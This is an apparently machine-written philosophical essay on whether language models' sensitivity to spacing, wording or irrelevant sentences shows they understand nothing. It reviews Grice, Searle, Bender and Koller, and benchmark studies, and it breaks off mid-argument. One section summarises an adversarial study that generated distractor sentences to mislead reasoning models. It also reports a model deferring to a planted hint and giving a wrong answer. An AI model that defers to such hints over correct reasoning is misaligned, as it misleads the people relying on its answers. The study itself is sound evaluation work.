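# Does confusion by non-semantic features of a prompt show that language models understand nothing?

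## Prompts, non-semantic features and the senses of understanding

A prompt is the text a person gives a large language model, such as a question, an instruction, or a long document with a request at the end. The model's answer depends mostly on what the person requested, but sometimes also on things that should make no difference, such as the spacing between words, the order of the answer options, or an irrelevant sentence. Some critics infer from such cases that language models understand nothing and only match patterns. Defenders reply that awkward wording confuses people too, or that a wrong answer to one version of a task is weak evidence about the underlying ability.

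The cases are puzzling because the models are otherwise capable. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that systems that solve advanced mathematical problems can fail on variations of old trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Whether such failures show a lack of understanding depends a good deal on what one means by "understanding" and by a feature that "should make no difference".

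### From prompt to answer

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths training adjusts. It operates on tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, but it need not be a word or mean anything. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The software picks a likely one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

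This is why the form of a prompt can affect the answer. A typing error or a doubled space hardly registers with a human reader, but it gives the network a different sequence of numbers. Tran (2026) catalogues 68 small changes to prompts in *perturber* and treats this as the mechanism common to all of them. A doubled space adds to the token count, but swapping a word for one that people often confuse with it can turn a right answer wrong even when the count stays the same. Some effect of form on the computation is therefore unavoidable, but it matters for the dispute only if it changes the answer.

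In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token over a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on example prompts with good responses, and on the judgements of human raters who compare its outputs. The newest models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because pretraining rewards next-token prediction. Anyone who reasons this way overlooks the later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. If they are right, nobody can settle what a model understands from its training objective alone, and the behaviour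 of the finished model is important evidence. That behaviour includes brittleness, which means that a model's answers get worse after a change that should make no difference to them.

### A definition by invariance

A non-semantic feature is a property of a prompt that can change while the content of the request stays the same. A change qualifies as non-semantic if the person is still making the same request and the same standard still separates right answers from wrong ones.

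Both conditions are needed. "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is 3 + 1?" have the same right answer but are different requests, so a child who can do only one of the sums has not been confused by form. The second condition concerns the standard for a right answer, not the exact characters that meet it. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question may change the correct letter from B to D, but the correct option stays the same. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), a study of worked examples in prompts, makes a related distinction between changes that preserve the task but may require a newly computed answer, such as altering the facts of a problem, and a stricter class that must leave the original answer correct. Altering the quantities in a sum so that the total is different preserves the task but changes the meaning.

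Researchers who build brittleness tests have to enforce some version of this definition. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) accepts a reworded problem only if it keeps the original numbers and correct answer, and uses a language model to check that it also keeps the meaning. Tran used Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether the meaning stayed the same in 313 pairs of original and altered text. It did in every pair that differed only in layout, in padding at the edges of the text, or in equivalent notations such as date formats. The rate was 0.74 for word-level noise, which includes typing errors and synonyms, and 0.15 for changes that deliberately altered the content.

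These figures are useful but rough. The judge is itself a language model, so its grasp of meaning is also in dispute. In one pair it rated as equivalent, "What is the capital of France" was changed to a question that begins "Why did the capital of France".

### Hard cases

Formatting is easy to classify, but an added irrelevant sentence is much harder, and much of the debate relies on examples of that kind. In a problem from a test developed by Apple researchers, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The expected total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A model that subtracts the five smaller kiwis gives 185, which the test counts as an error.

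Yet a cooperative reader has some reason to think that the small kiwis matter. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation expect one another to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, and use these expectations to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. When a remark seems irrelevant, the hearer looks for a reading that makes it relevant. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is getting on at a new job in a bank and is told that he has not been to prison yet. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) explains that the hearer can treat the remark as relevant by supposing that the speaker thinks the friend is potentially dishonest. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later built a theory on relevance, and *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) summarises its central presumption, that an utterance is relevant enough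 to be worth the effort of processing it. A reader who starts from that presumption may well wonder whether Oliver's small kiwis should be counted. As *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) points out, the expectations that let listeners recover unstated meanings also mislead them when speaker and listener reason from different background assumptions.

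A blog post, *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), tried the kiwi problem on a free version of ChatGPT with a warning that the question came from a test and might contain irrelevant information meant to mislead. The model ignored the remark about size and answered 190. This was a single exchange, with no comparison run without the warning, so it illustrates the point without proving it, though the point still seems right. The extra sentence doesn't change what counts as a right answer in a school exam, where pupils expect distractors, but it might in a conversation with a fruit buyer. An irrelevant sentence is a non-semantic feature only when the setting or the prompt itself makes clear that it is irrelevant.

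*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems. The variant renames the characters in 341 pairs and writes the numbers differently in the other 336, for instance "5 dollars" for "$5". Strictly speaking, renaming a character changes the meaning, since a story about Maria's apples does not mean the same as one about Chen's. But the request for a number stays the same, which is why the definition concerns the content of the request and not the meaning of every sentence in the prompt. A new name can also make a sentence ambiguous. If "Mary" replaces "Tom" in "Anna told Tom that she had won", it is no longer clear who won. *Fragile Reasoning* excludes any pair in which the change introduces an ambiguity.

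A misspelling is non-semantic when a competent reader can recover the intended word, as with "recieve". It can affect the meaning when it produces another real word and the context doesn't show which word was intended. For example, someone who asks for help with a "dairy" may mean a milk business or a diary. And if the user wants the text proofread or its letters counted, the request is about the spelling.

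The dialect of a prompt can be evidence about its content. A British cook who asks for a biscuit recipe wants roughly what an American would call a cookie, so the spelling "flavour" earlier in the prompt helps determine what would be a good answer. Dialects also differ in grammar. In African American English, "he be working" describes a habit, so carelessly converting "he is working" into "he be working" changes the claim. Rewriting a prompt in another dialect preserves the request only if the person rewriting it knows both dialects.

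Much the same is true of syntax. Putting "the dog chased the cat" into the passive doesn't change who chased whom, but swapping the names in "Jerry loves Paul" changes who loves whom. Some cases fall in between. "Every student read one book" allows a different book for each student, while "one book was read by every student" suggests a single book. Even the order of two clauses can carry information. "Kate finished her homework and went to bed" suggests that she did the homework first, and swapping the clauses suggests that she went to bed first.

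An edit that is harmless in one prompt may change the request in another, so no list of edits can settle in advance which features are non-semantic. A report that a model is brittle is reliable only to the extent that the prompts it pairs make the same request.

### Two ways to go wrong

A model can change its answer when only the wording of a question has changed, or keep its answer when the meaning has changed. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) has a set of questions that shows the difference. "What is the official language of France?" and "Which language holds official status in France?" should get the same answer, so a model that answers "French" to the first and "Latin" to the second has been confused by form. "What is the national currency of France?" looks much like the first question but needs a different answer, so a model that answers "French" to it has missed a change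 of meaning.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman, whose work Keller and Eisenmann describe, gives a well-known example of the missed change. In a standard test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so believes it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and the right answer changes. GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, often passed the original test but still treated the character with the transparent bag as mistaken. A later study by Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappear when the prompt spells out what transparency implies, which suggests that the model lacked a fact about bags more than a notion of belief. Unanswerable questions, such as those in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior*, also test whether a model misses a change. A model that still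 answers confidently is following a habit that no longer fits the question.

The opposite failure, changing the answer when the meaning is constant, is usually measured by counting flips. *Fragile Reasoning* counts a flip whenever a model solves the original problem and then fails on the variant. Average accuracy can hide flips. Tran found that swapping easily confused words changed around fifty of each model's answers but barely changed its net accuracy, because the edit repaired about as many answers as it broke. The repaired answers are poor evidence of understanding, because the model got them right only when the question contained the wrong word.

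How stable a model appears also depends on what counts as a changed answer. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added five kinds of noise to descriptions of moral situations and gave them to eight models. The noise often changed how many morally relevant points a model listed, but generally not the moral content of the lists, so counting points alone would have made the models look less stable than they were. According to the paper, invariance tests can expose outputs that depend on irrelevant features, but they cannot establish that an output is correct. A program that prints "French" in reply to every prompt would never change its answer. A system that understands its prompts has to keep its answer when the meaning stays the same and revise it when the meaning changes, and testing for one of these does not establish the other.

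### Three senses of understanding

"Understanding" is at least as hard to define as "non-semantic". In one sense, to understand is to comprehend a sentence. Rumfitt (1998), in *Meaning and understanding*, describes an approach in the philosophy of language that explains this kind of understanding as "the correct recovery of meaning". Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, a much-discussed sceptical paper, give a more formal definition along these lines. They take meaning to be a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use e to get across. To understand is to retrieve i from e. They distinguish this intent from the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context of use. The distinction is useful in the kiwi problem, where the conventional meaning of the remark about small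 kiwis is plain but the speaker's reason for making it is not.

Understanding can also mean grasping how the parts of a subject fit together. Somebody can comprehend every sentence in a chess manual and still not see why the recommended moves are good. Philosophers call this objectual understanding, because its object is a subject matter such as chess or algebra. In *Types of understanding*, Baumberger distinguishes it from understanding that something is so and understanding why it is so, and argues that neither objectual understanding nor the understanding of explanations is just a form of knowledge. The philosophical literature keeps objectual understanding fairly separate from comprehension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) deals mainly with how people understand the natural world and one another, and only occasionally discusses concepts and languages.

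The word "understanding" can also refer to the experience of a sentence or a proof making sense. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have. It denies that language models have the second kind. Whether functional understanding could exist without consciousness is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that those who do not tie understanding to consciousness might allow that a program could create understanding without consciousness.

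The dispute about brittleness is mainly about comprehension and the grasp of a subject. An answer that changes with the spacing of a prompt is evidence about how a system handles requests, but it is hard to see how it could be evidence for or against experience. The same error can point to a lack of either comprehension or grasp. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis may have misread what the questioner wanted, or it may have failed to see that size makes no difference to a count. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws finer distinctions between forming a concept, keeping track of facts about a changing world, and finding a compact principle that connects the facts.

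### What brittleness might show

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability to do a task, from performance, what a system does on a given occasion. A test score measures performance, which may fall short of competence or overstate it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about beliefs because the wording of the question puzzles her. A model may pass a test because the questions and answers were in its training data.

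Suppose a model solves a set of word problems, then fails on a third of them after someone renames the characters. One could draw at least three conclusions from this, which differ greatly in strength.

The most modest conclusion is that we should be less confident that the model understands. This follows if such failures are more likely in a system without understanding than in one with it. For example, someone who starts at even odds and expects these failures in 90% of systems that lack understanding and 30% of systems that have it should, by Bayes' rule, lower the probability of understanding from 0.5 to 0.25. If the two estimates were nearly equal, the failures would barely change the probability.

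A stronger conclusion is that the model does not understand the task tested, here solving arithmetic word problems. Critics usually reach it by the robustness strategy. When a model's success does not carry over to other versions of a task, they infer that it never had the ability. They then have to address the gap between competence and performance, since something other than a lack of the ability may have caused the failures.

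The strongest conclusion is that the model understands nothing. A critic who draws it needs a reason to extend the verdict from word problems to every other task, including those on which the model is not brittle. We can be less confident that a model understands arithmetic and still think it has an excellent command of French. If understanding comes in degrees, as some theories allow, a critic could also conclude that the model understands a little.

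### The Chinese Room and the octopus

The most famous arguments that machines understand nothing do not rely on brittleness. Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to claims about programs that answered questions about short stories. Such a program could be given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burned to a crisp, and could answer that he had not eaten it.

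Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". He gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still does not understand a word of Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks. Searle granted that understanding has degrees, ranking his French below his English and his German below his French, but he put the computer's understanding at zero. When critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese, he proposed that the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man would then contain the whole system and, in Searle's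 view, would understand no more than before.

Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the man in the room answers perfectly. It therefore applies with equal force to a language model that blunders when somebody doubles a space and to one with no such brittleness.

Bender and Koller apply a related idea to systems that learn from text. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually cuts in, posing as B. O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O cannot build one because it has never come across a coconut or a rope. But it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do, and A may be satisfied. When a bear attacks and A begs for help making a weapon from sticks, O cannot give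 any useful help.

This is to some extent an argument from failure, as the bear example suggests, since Bender and Koller predict that a system with access only to linguistic form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. But they derive that prediction from an earlier argument, that the training data contain only one side of the relation between expressions and intents, so a system cannot learn the other side from them. By the same reasoning, O understood nothing even when its reply about the catapult satisfied A, because A supplied the meaning. Their treatment of machine translation makes it especially clear that the argument does not start from failure. Systems that learn from unpaired texts in two languages might one day translate as accurately as those that learn from matched translations. Bender and Koller concede that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest it could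 instead be taken to show that accurate translation does not require understanding.

Unlike Searle's, their argument covers only systems that learn solely by predicting strings, and they exempt training data that carry information beyond form. Whether human feedback on a chatbot's answers supplies such information is an open question. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) identifies five positions on machine semantics, which differ partly on this question.

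The main replies to the octopus thought experiment also have little to do with error rates. Van Duijn and colleagues report two of them. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which text can teach. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that a model may inherit reference from the community whose writings it learned from, much as a person can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it. Someone can accept either view and still concede that a given model is very brittle, or reject both without pointing to a single wrong answer.

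## How often models are confused by the form of a prompt

The argument from brittleness depends on how often models go wrong, unlike the arguments from Searle's room and the octopus. If rearranging a prompt changes one correct answer in a thousand to a wrong one, a critic has much weaker evidence than if it changes one in three. Researchers have reported both small and large effects, for different models and different changes, and the largest were in models that developers have long since replaced.

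### Early results, 2023 and 2024

The best-known figure for the effect of layout is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which defines a small grammar of prompt layouts. Each prompt consists of fields such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", and each field has a label, a separator and a slot for text. The grammar varies the capitalisation of the labels, the separators, the spacing and the style of numbering, for instance "(A)" or "[A]", but keeps the words the same, so the changes are about as purely non-semantic as changes to a prompt can be.

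The researchers took 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, tried ten random layouts on each, and subtracted the accuracy with the worst layout from the accuracy with the best. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, a mid-sized open model that Meta released in 2023. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 layouts, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Gaps remained in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions. The 76 points that people quote is therefore an extreme, about ten times the median, though 7.5 points is still a lot for changes in punctuation and capitals.

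Layouts that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points with one layout, the other model won by at least two points with a different layout about 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues concluded that a layout may not be good or bad in itself.

Part of these gaps may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) traces much of the apparent sensitivity to two common scoring methods. One searches the output for an answer in a fixed format, which can mark a right answer wrong because the model phrased it unexpectedly. The other compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, without letting it write an answer. When a language model judged the meaning of the outputs instead, performance and the ranking of four open models both varied much less from prompt to prompt. The rank correlation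 between prompts rose from 0.31 to 0.92, where 1 means the order never changes and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

Sclar and colleagues mostly compared option probabilities, and the gaps they found grew when they required the output to begin with the exact expected answer. This fits the suspicion that strict scoring inflates the effect. Layout still affected LLaMA-2, since the option probabilities also come from the model, but the 76-point gap probably overstates how differently it would have answered a person.

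The kiwi problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the other well-known early study. It turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, and tested 25 models. The score of Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst versions. Changing only the names moved scores less than changing the numbers. Only the result for names is about form, because new numbers make a different problem.

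Gemma2-9B's scores vary no more than one would expect by chance from a model with its average. If a model got each question right at random with a probability of 0.79, roughly Gemma2-9B's average, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 points, from one version to the next. Mirzadeh and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3 points for Gemma2-9B. The variation does show that the model solves a template with some fillings and not with others, because a model that always solved or always failed a given template would have no variation.

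Most models also did worse on the new versions than on the original questions, which might mean the originals had leaked into their training data. Gemma2-9B's score fell from 87% to 79%. The score of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that these drops are not statistically significant under the assumptions some of the study's critics prefer.

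Irrelevant clauses had a far larger effect. When one was added to each problem, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of the small Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Accuracy also fell for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason in steps, from 92.7% to 77.4%. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question asks how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off everything and answered $261.90. That is hard to defend as a sensible reading, since the question gives current prices and asks about the present.

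Other items are less clear. One gives the prices of ten loaves of bread and ten muffins, and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini left out the donated items and got $39. A person might do the same, because the word "if" presents the donation as a condition of the question. Failing such an item doesn't show whether a model is matching patterns or being too cooperative.

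The researchers also ran a version that partly addresses this worry. They put eight solved problems before the question, each with its own irrelevant remark that the solution ignored, to show the model that it could ignore such remarks. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Misplaced cooperation does not seem to be the whole explanation, at least for those two small models.

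### Set membership

By 2025 models were good enough that researchers looked for brittleness in much simpler tasks, or searched for it automatically. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked questions of the form "Is apple an element of the set {pear, plum, apple, raspberry}?" They used 22 sets of four words or numbers, such as the suits of cards or the points of the compass, and listed the members in every possible order, which gave 3,024 distinct queries. They wrote each query in 2,880 ways, in English or as a few lines of code, and gave all 8.7 million prompts to each of seven open models, for a total of over 60 million responses.

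Accuracy ranged from 94.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, to 99.9% for Qwen2.5-32B. There were so many prompts that the models still made hundreds of thousands of errors, and many of these depended on features irrelevant to set membership. Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly when asked whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains "East", but incorrectly when the last two suits were swapped. A few per cent of queries were inconsistent, meaning that at least one ordering of the set produced an error. This is well above the overall error rate.

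Some models did better when the set came before the question, and others did better when the question came first. In one of the two groups of English wordings, no wording produced perfect results from all seven models, but several wordings in the other groups did.

The meaning of the words also interfered. The researchers sometimes removed a member from a set and asked whether it was still there, for instance whether {South, West, East} contains "North". Five of the seven models wrongly answered yes more often for the removed word than for an unrelated one. Membership in a listed set depends only on which words are in the list, so this influence of meaning would be odd if the models had access only to form.

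Hergert and colleagues conclude that the models lack "a crisp and robust set concept". That seems fair if "robust" means no ordering or wording ever causes an error. But every prompt began by telling the models to answer in a single word, so they couldn't check the list in writing, and the best model still made only about one error in a thousand. That will probably impress anyone who allows for slips, though someone who thinks a grasp of sets has to be perfect will still count the errors against the model.

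### Cats and other irrelevant sentences

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any mathematics problem. They had GPT-4o write additions to problems that DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without long reasoning, could normally solve, and revise each addition up to twenty times until V3 failed. This worked on 574 of 1,618 problems. About a fifth of those 574 altered problems also misled DeepSeek R1, a stronger model trained to reason at length. When people checked the altered problems that misled R1, they found that only 60% still meant the same as the original, so an automatic search for non-semantic changes also produces many that alter a problem's meaning.

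The researchers found three sentences that did not depend on the problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They tested each on 225 new problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs also roughly tripled, to 8.0%.

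These combined rates count a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so the model has three chances to make an error. If the 1.5% is the chance of an error on a single attempt, and errors are independent, three attempts without a misleading sentence would produce at least one error 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of the time. The true figure is lower because errors are more likely on hard problems and so aren't really independent, but comparing the combined rate with 1.5% still overstates the attack's effect. The results for single sentences are more informative. The advice on saving multiplied R1's errors by 1.7, the question about 175 doubled them, and the sentence about cats had no effect (a factor of 1.0). On the smaller model, the sentence about cats raised errors by 24%. Yet according to the abstract, that sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

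The added sentence that misled R1 most often asked whether the answer was around 175. It was also the most relevant of the added sentences, because it reads as a hint. R1 solved one triangle problem correctly, with the answer 61, in 2,346 tokens. With the hint added, it wrote 16,420 tokens, reached contradictions, wrote that the problem "suggests the answer could be around 175", and gave 175. This is a bad mistake, but it looks more like deference to the person asking than confusion by form. The added sentences also made models write more even when the answer stayed right. In about 16% of cases, R1's response was more than twice as long as its original one.

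Many requests have no single right answer. Changing the form of such a request can change the response without producing an error that could be counted. Lacalamita (2026), in *PARSE*, asked three small or older models for film recommendations and for judgements about whether particular uses of personal data are appropriate. Grammatical rewrites made little difference. Typing errors and rewrites in another dialect moved the recommendations towards highly rated, generic films and made the privacy judgements more restrictive. A dialect can be evidence about what someone wants, so not every such shift is a fault, but it's hard to see why typing errors should make recommendations more generic.

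### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark, is the most recent large study and tests far stronger models. The researchers started with social media posts in which people showed new models making silly mistakes. They used these to list elementary skills, such as counting objects, sorting a list, following an arrow or noticing that a question has a false premise. They then wrote new questions, each with several variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture. The final test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four; 57 families are text only and 79 include images.

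The researchers kept a first question only if at least one of five models had answered it wrongly at least once in four tries, and a variant only if at least one of seven models had answered it wrongly. The test therefore consists of questions already known to cause errors, and its error rates do not carry over to everyday use. However, the selection did not target the leading models, because 16 of the 18 in the main comparison came out after the collection ended.

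The more important limit here is that the variants keep the skill and logic of the task, but not always the answer or even the exact request. In one family, which shows coloured lettering, one prompt asks for the colour of the second letter in every word, another for the colour of the third letter, and another for the colour of every vowel. These are different requests by the definition used so far, and a model may fail the vowel prompt simply because that task is harder. The benchmark therefore measures how reliably a model handles closely related tasks, not only its sensitivity to form.

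Each model answered each prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, the scores for that prompt are:

pass@1 = c / 6

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a single try, and pass^4 is the chance that four of the six answers, drawn at random, are all right. A prompt that the model gets right five times out of six has a pass@1 of 83% and a pass^4 of 5/15, or 33%. Family pass^4 is the product of the pass^4 scores for the family's four prompts. It estimates the chance that 16 tries, four at each prompt, all succeed. If the model never solves one of the prompts, the family's score is zero, even if the model always solves the other three.

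| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best. Repeating a prompt barely lowered its score, from 97.8% to 97.5%, so it either solved a given prompt nearly every time or failed it nearly every time. Requiring success on four different prompts caused almost all of the further fall to 92.4%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and half from prompts that it solved on only some tries.

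Family pass^4 is a strict score because small error rates compound. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole families. The score also counts every refusal as a failure. Counting Claude Fable 5.2's refusals and unfinished answers as correct would raise its family score from 73.7% to 76.9%.

The matching score for the best case, family pass@4, is the chance that at least one of the 16 tries succeeds, and it was at or near 100% for every model. Kelly and colleagues take this as a sign that models rarely fail elementary tasks because they lack the underlying capability. This is rather weak evidence, because a model that always failed three of the four prompts and always solved the fourth would also score 100% on that family.

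### A test for a missing ability

The pattern of failures within families is better evidence. If a model cannot do a kind of task at all, such as following an arrow in a picture, it should fail all four prompts in a family that requires it. If the failures instead come from quirks of single prompts, or from chance, failing one prompt should be a poor predictor of failing the other three.

Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's leading models, had a pass^4 of 93.8% on single prompts. If its failures fell on prompts independently, it would succeed on a whole family of four prompts 77.4% of the time (0.938⁴). If its failures always fell together, so that each family was either entirely reliable or entirely unreliable, the rate for families would also be 93.8%. The observed rate for families was 80.5%, about a fifth of the way from 77.4% to 93.8%.

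The other strong models were similar. For the top twelve, the observed rate was between 1.9 and 7.8 points above what independent failures would give. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models failed at all, depending on the model, it failed on just one prompt and solved the other three on all six tries. The first question in a family was about as hard as its variants, so the models had not just learned one standard version.

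Most failures, then, do not look like the absence of a whole skill. Failures within a family coincide slightly more often than they would if they were independent. This could be because some skills really are missing, or because all four pictures in some families happen to be hard to make out.

The remaining failures don't seem to be random slips, because different models tend to fail the same prompt. At least two of the 18 models failed in 122 families, and in 83 of those a single prompt accounted for at least half of all the failed tries. In families where three or more models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt in the family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other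 three prompts together produced 11. The researchers had checked that family by hand and found its logic consistent and its answer unambiguous.

That variant is hard for models from three different companies. It may require a finer ability than the family as a whole does, such as telling overlapping objects apart. Kelly and colleagues found that 16% of the failures they analysed involved an object that was partly hidden or drawn over. A model might be able to count in general but not be able to count keys bunched on a ring, and the test for a missing ability would not detect this because it works on whole families. The models may also share a weakness because they were trained in similar ways.

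In the studies of pure form, failures varied more from model to model. Sclar and colleagues found that good layouts for one model were often poor for another, and Hergert and colleagues found only modest overlap between the errors of most pairs of models. If the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* were mainly reactions to surface form, they would probably vary in the same way. Instead they cluster on the same prompts, which suggests that many of these prompts are harder in substance. The comparison is loose, since the older studies used weaker models and different tasks, but it is another reason not to read the family scores as rates of confusion by form.

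### Text, images and longer reasoning

Most of the errors have little to do with language, so a system that made them may still have understood the question. A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second model, used as a check, attributed 72% to it. Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were close, either off by one or with a single wrong element.

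Models do better on the text-only families, which are more relevant to the dispute about understanding. The nine best models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on text, against 64% to 89% on families with images. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% in the category for mathematics and rule-following, which covers tasks such as reversing a sequence or obeying a restriction on format. That is equivalent to failing less than one family in 40. It scored 88.9% in the smaller category for reasoning and language, equivalent to failing two families in 18. With so few families, that figure could easily be several points off in either direction.

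The remaining errors include the missed changes of meaning described earlier. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle whose key detail the researchers had changed. On text, the small models made 111 of the 132 mistakes in carrying out simple procedures. In 42 of the 132, the response worked out the right result step by step but stated a different one at the end.

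Letting a model write more intermediate reasoning before it answers can raise its score considerably. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 rose from 63.1% with little reasoning to 80.5% with a lot. Most of the gain was in mathematics and rule-following, where its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. It rose from 63.1% to 83.7% on reasoning and language, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 35.3% to 67.6% overall. A little reasoning is often enough to get most of the improvement. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, scored 8.0% with none, 36.6% with a little and 44.7% with a lot. Gemini 4 Neon, however, did no better at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest.

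Hergert and colleagues required one-word answers, and most of the models in the 2023 and 2024 studies had no training in extended reasoning. A good part of the brittleness in these older results may have arisen because the models had to answer immediately.

### What people find difficult

*Humanity's First Exam* also tested four people on all 315 first questions written before the final selection. Working alone with pen and paper or a blank document, they got 80.3% right, typically taking a minute or two per question. They got 90.8% right on the 136 questions that were kept, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved.

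People and models had trouble with different things. People were least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and most accurate on vision (84%). Models were most accurate on mathematics and rule-following (98%) and least accurate on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest categories.

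The reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 human errors to the person rather than to a flawed question. One question concerned a made-up event, and three of the four people answered it with the name of a genuine treaty. Another asked for all the capital letters in a sentence, and again three people got the list wrong by a missing or extra letter. If a language model had made either mistake, someone might well have posted it as proof that the model understands nothing.

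The comparison does not extend to reliability, because each person answered only the first question of a family, once. There is therefore no human score for families to compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. If people had an independent 90.8% chance of answering each of four related prompts correctly, they would get all four right on a single pass 68% of the time. But their errors may well cluster, with some people weak at counting letters and others at logic. Finding out would require testing people on all four variants.

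## The argument from confusion to no understanding, premise by premise

At its simplest, the argument from brittleness is a short deduction:

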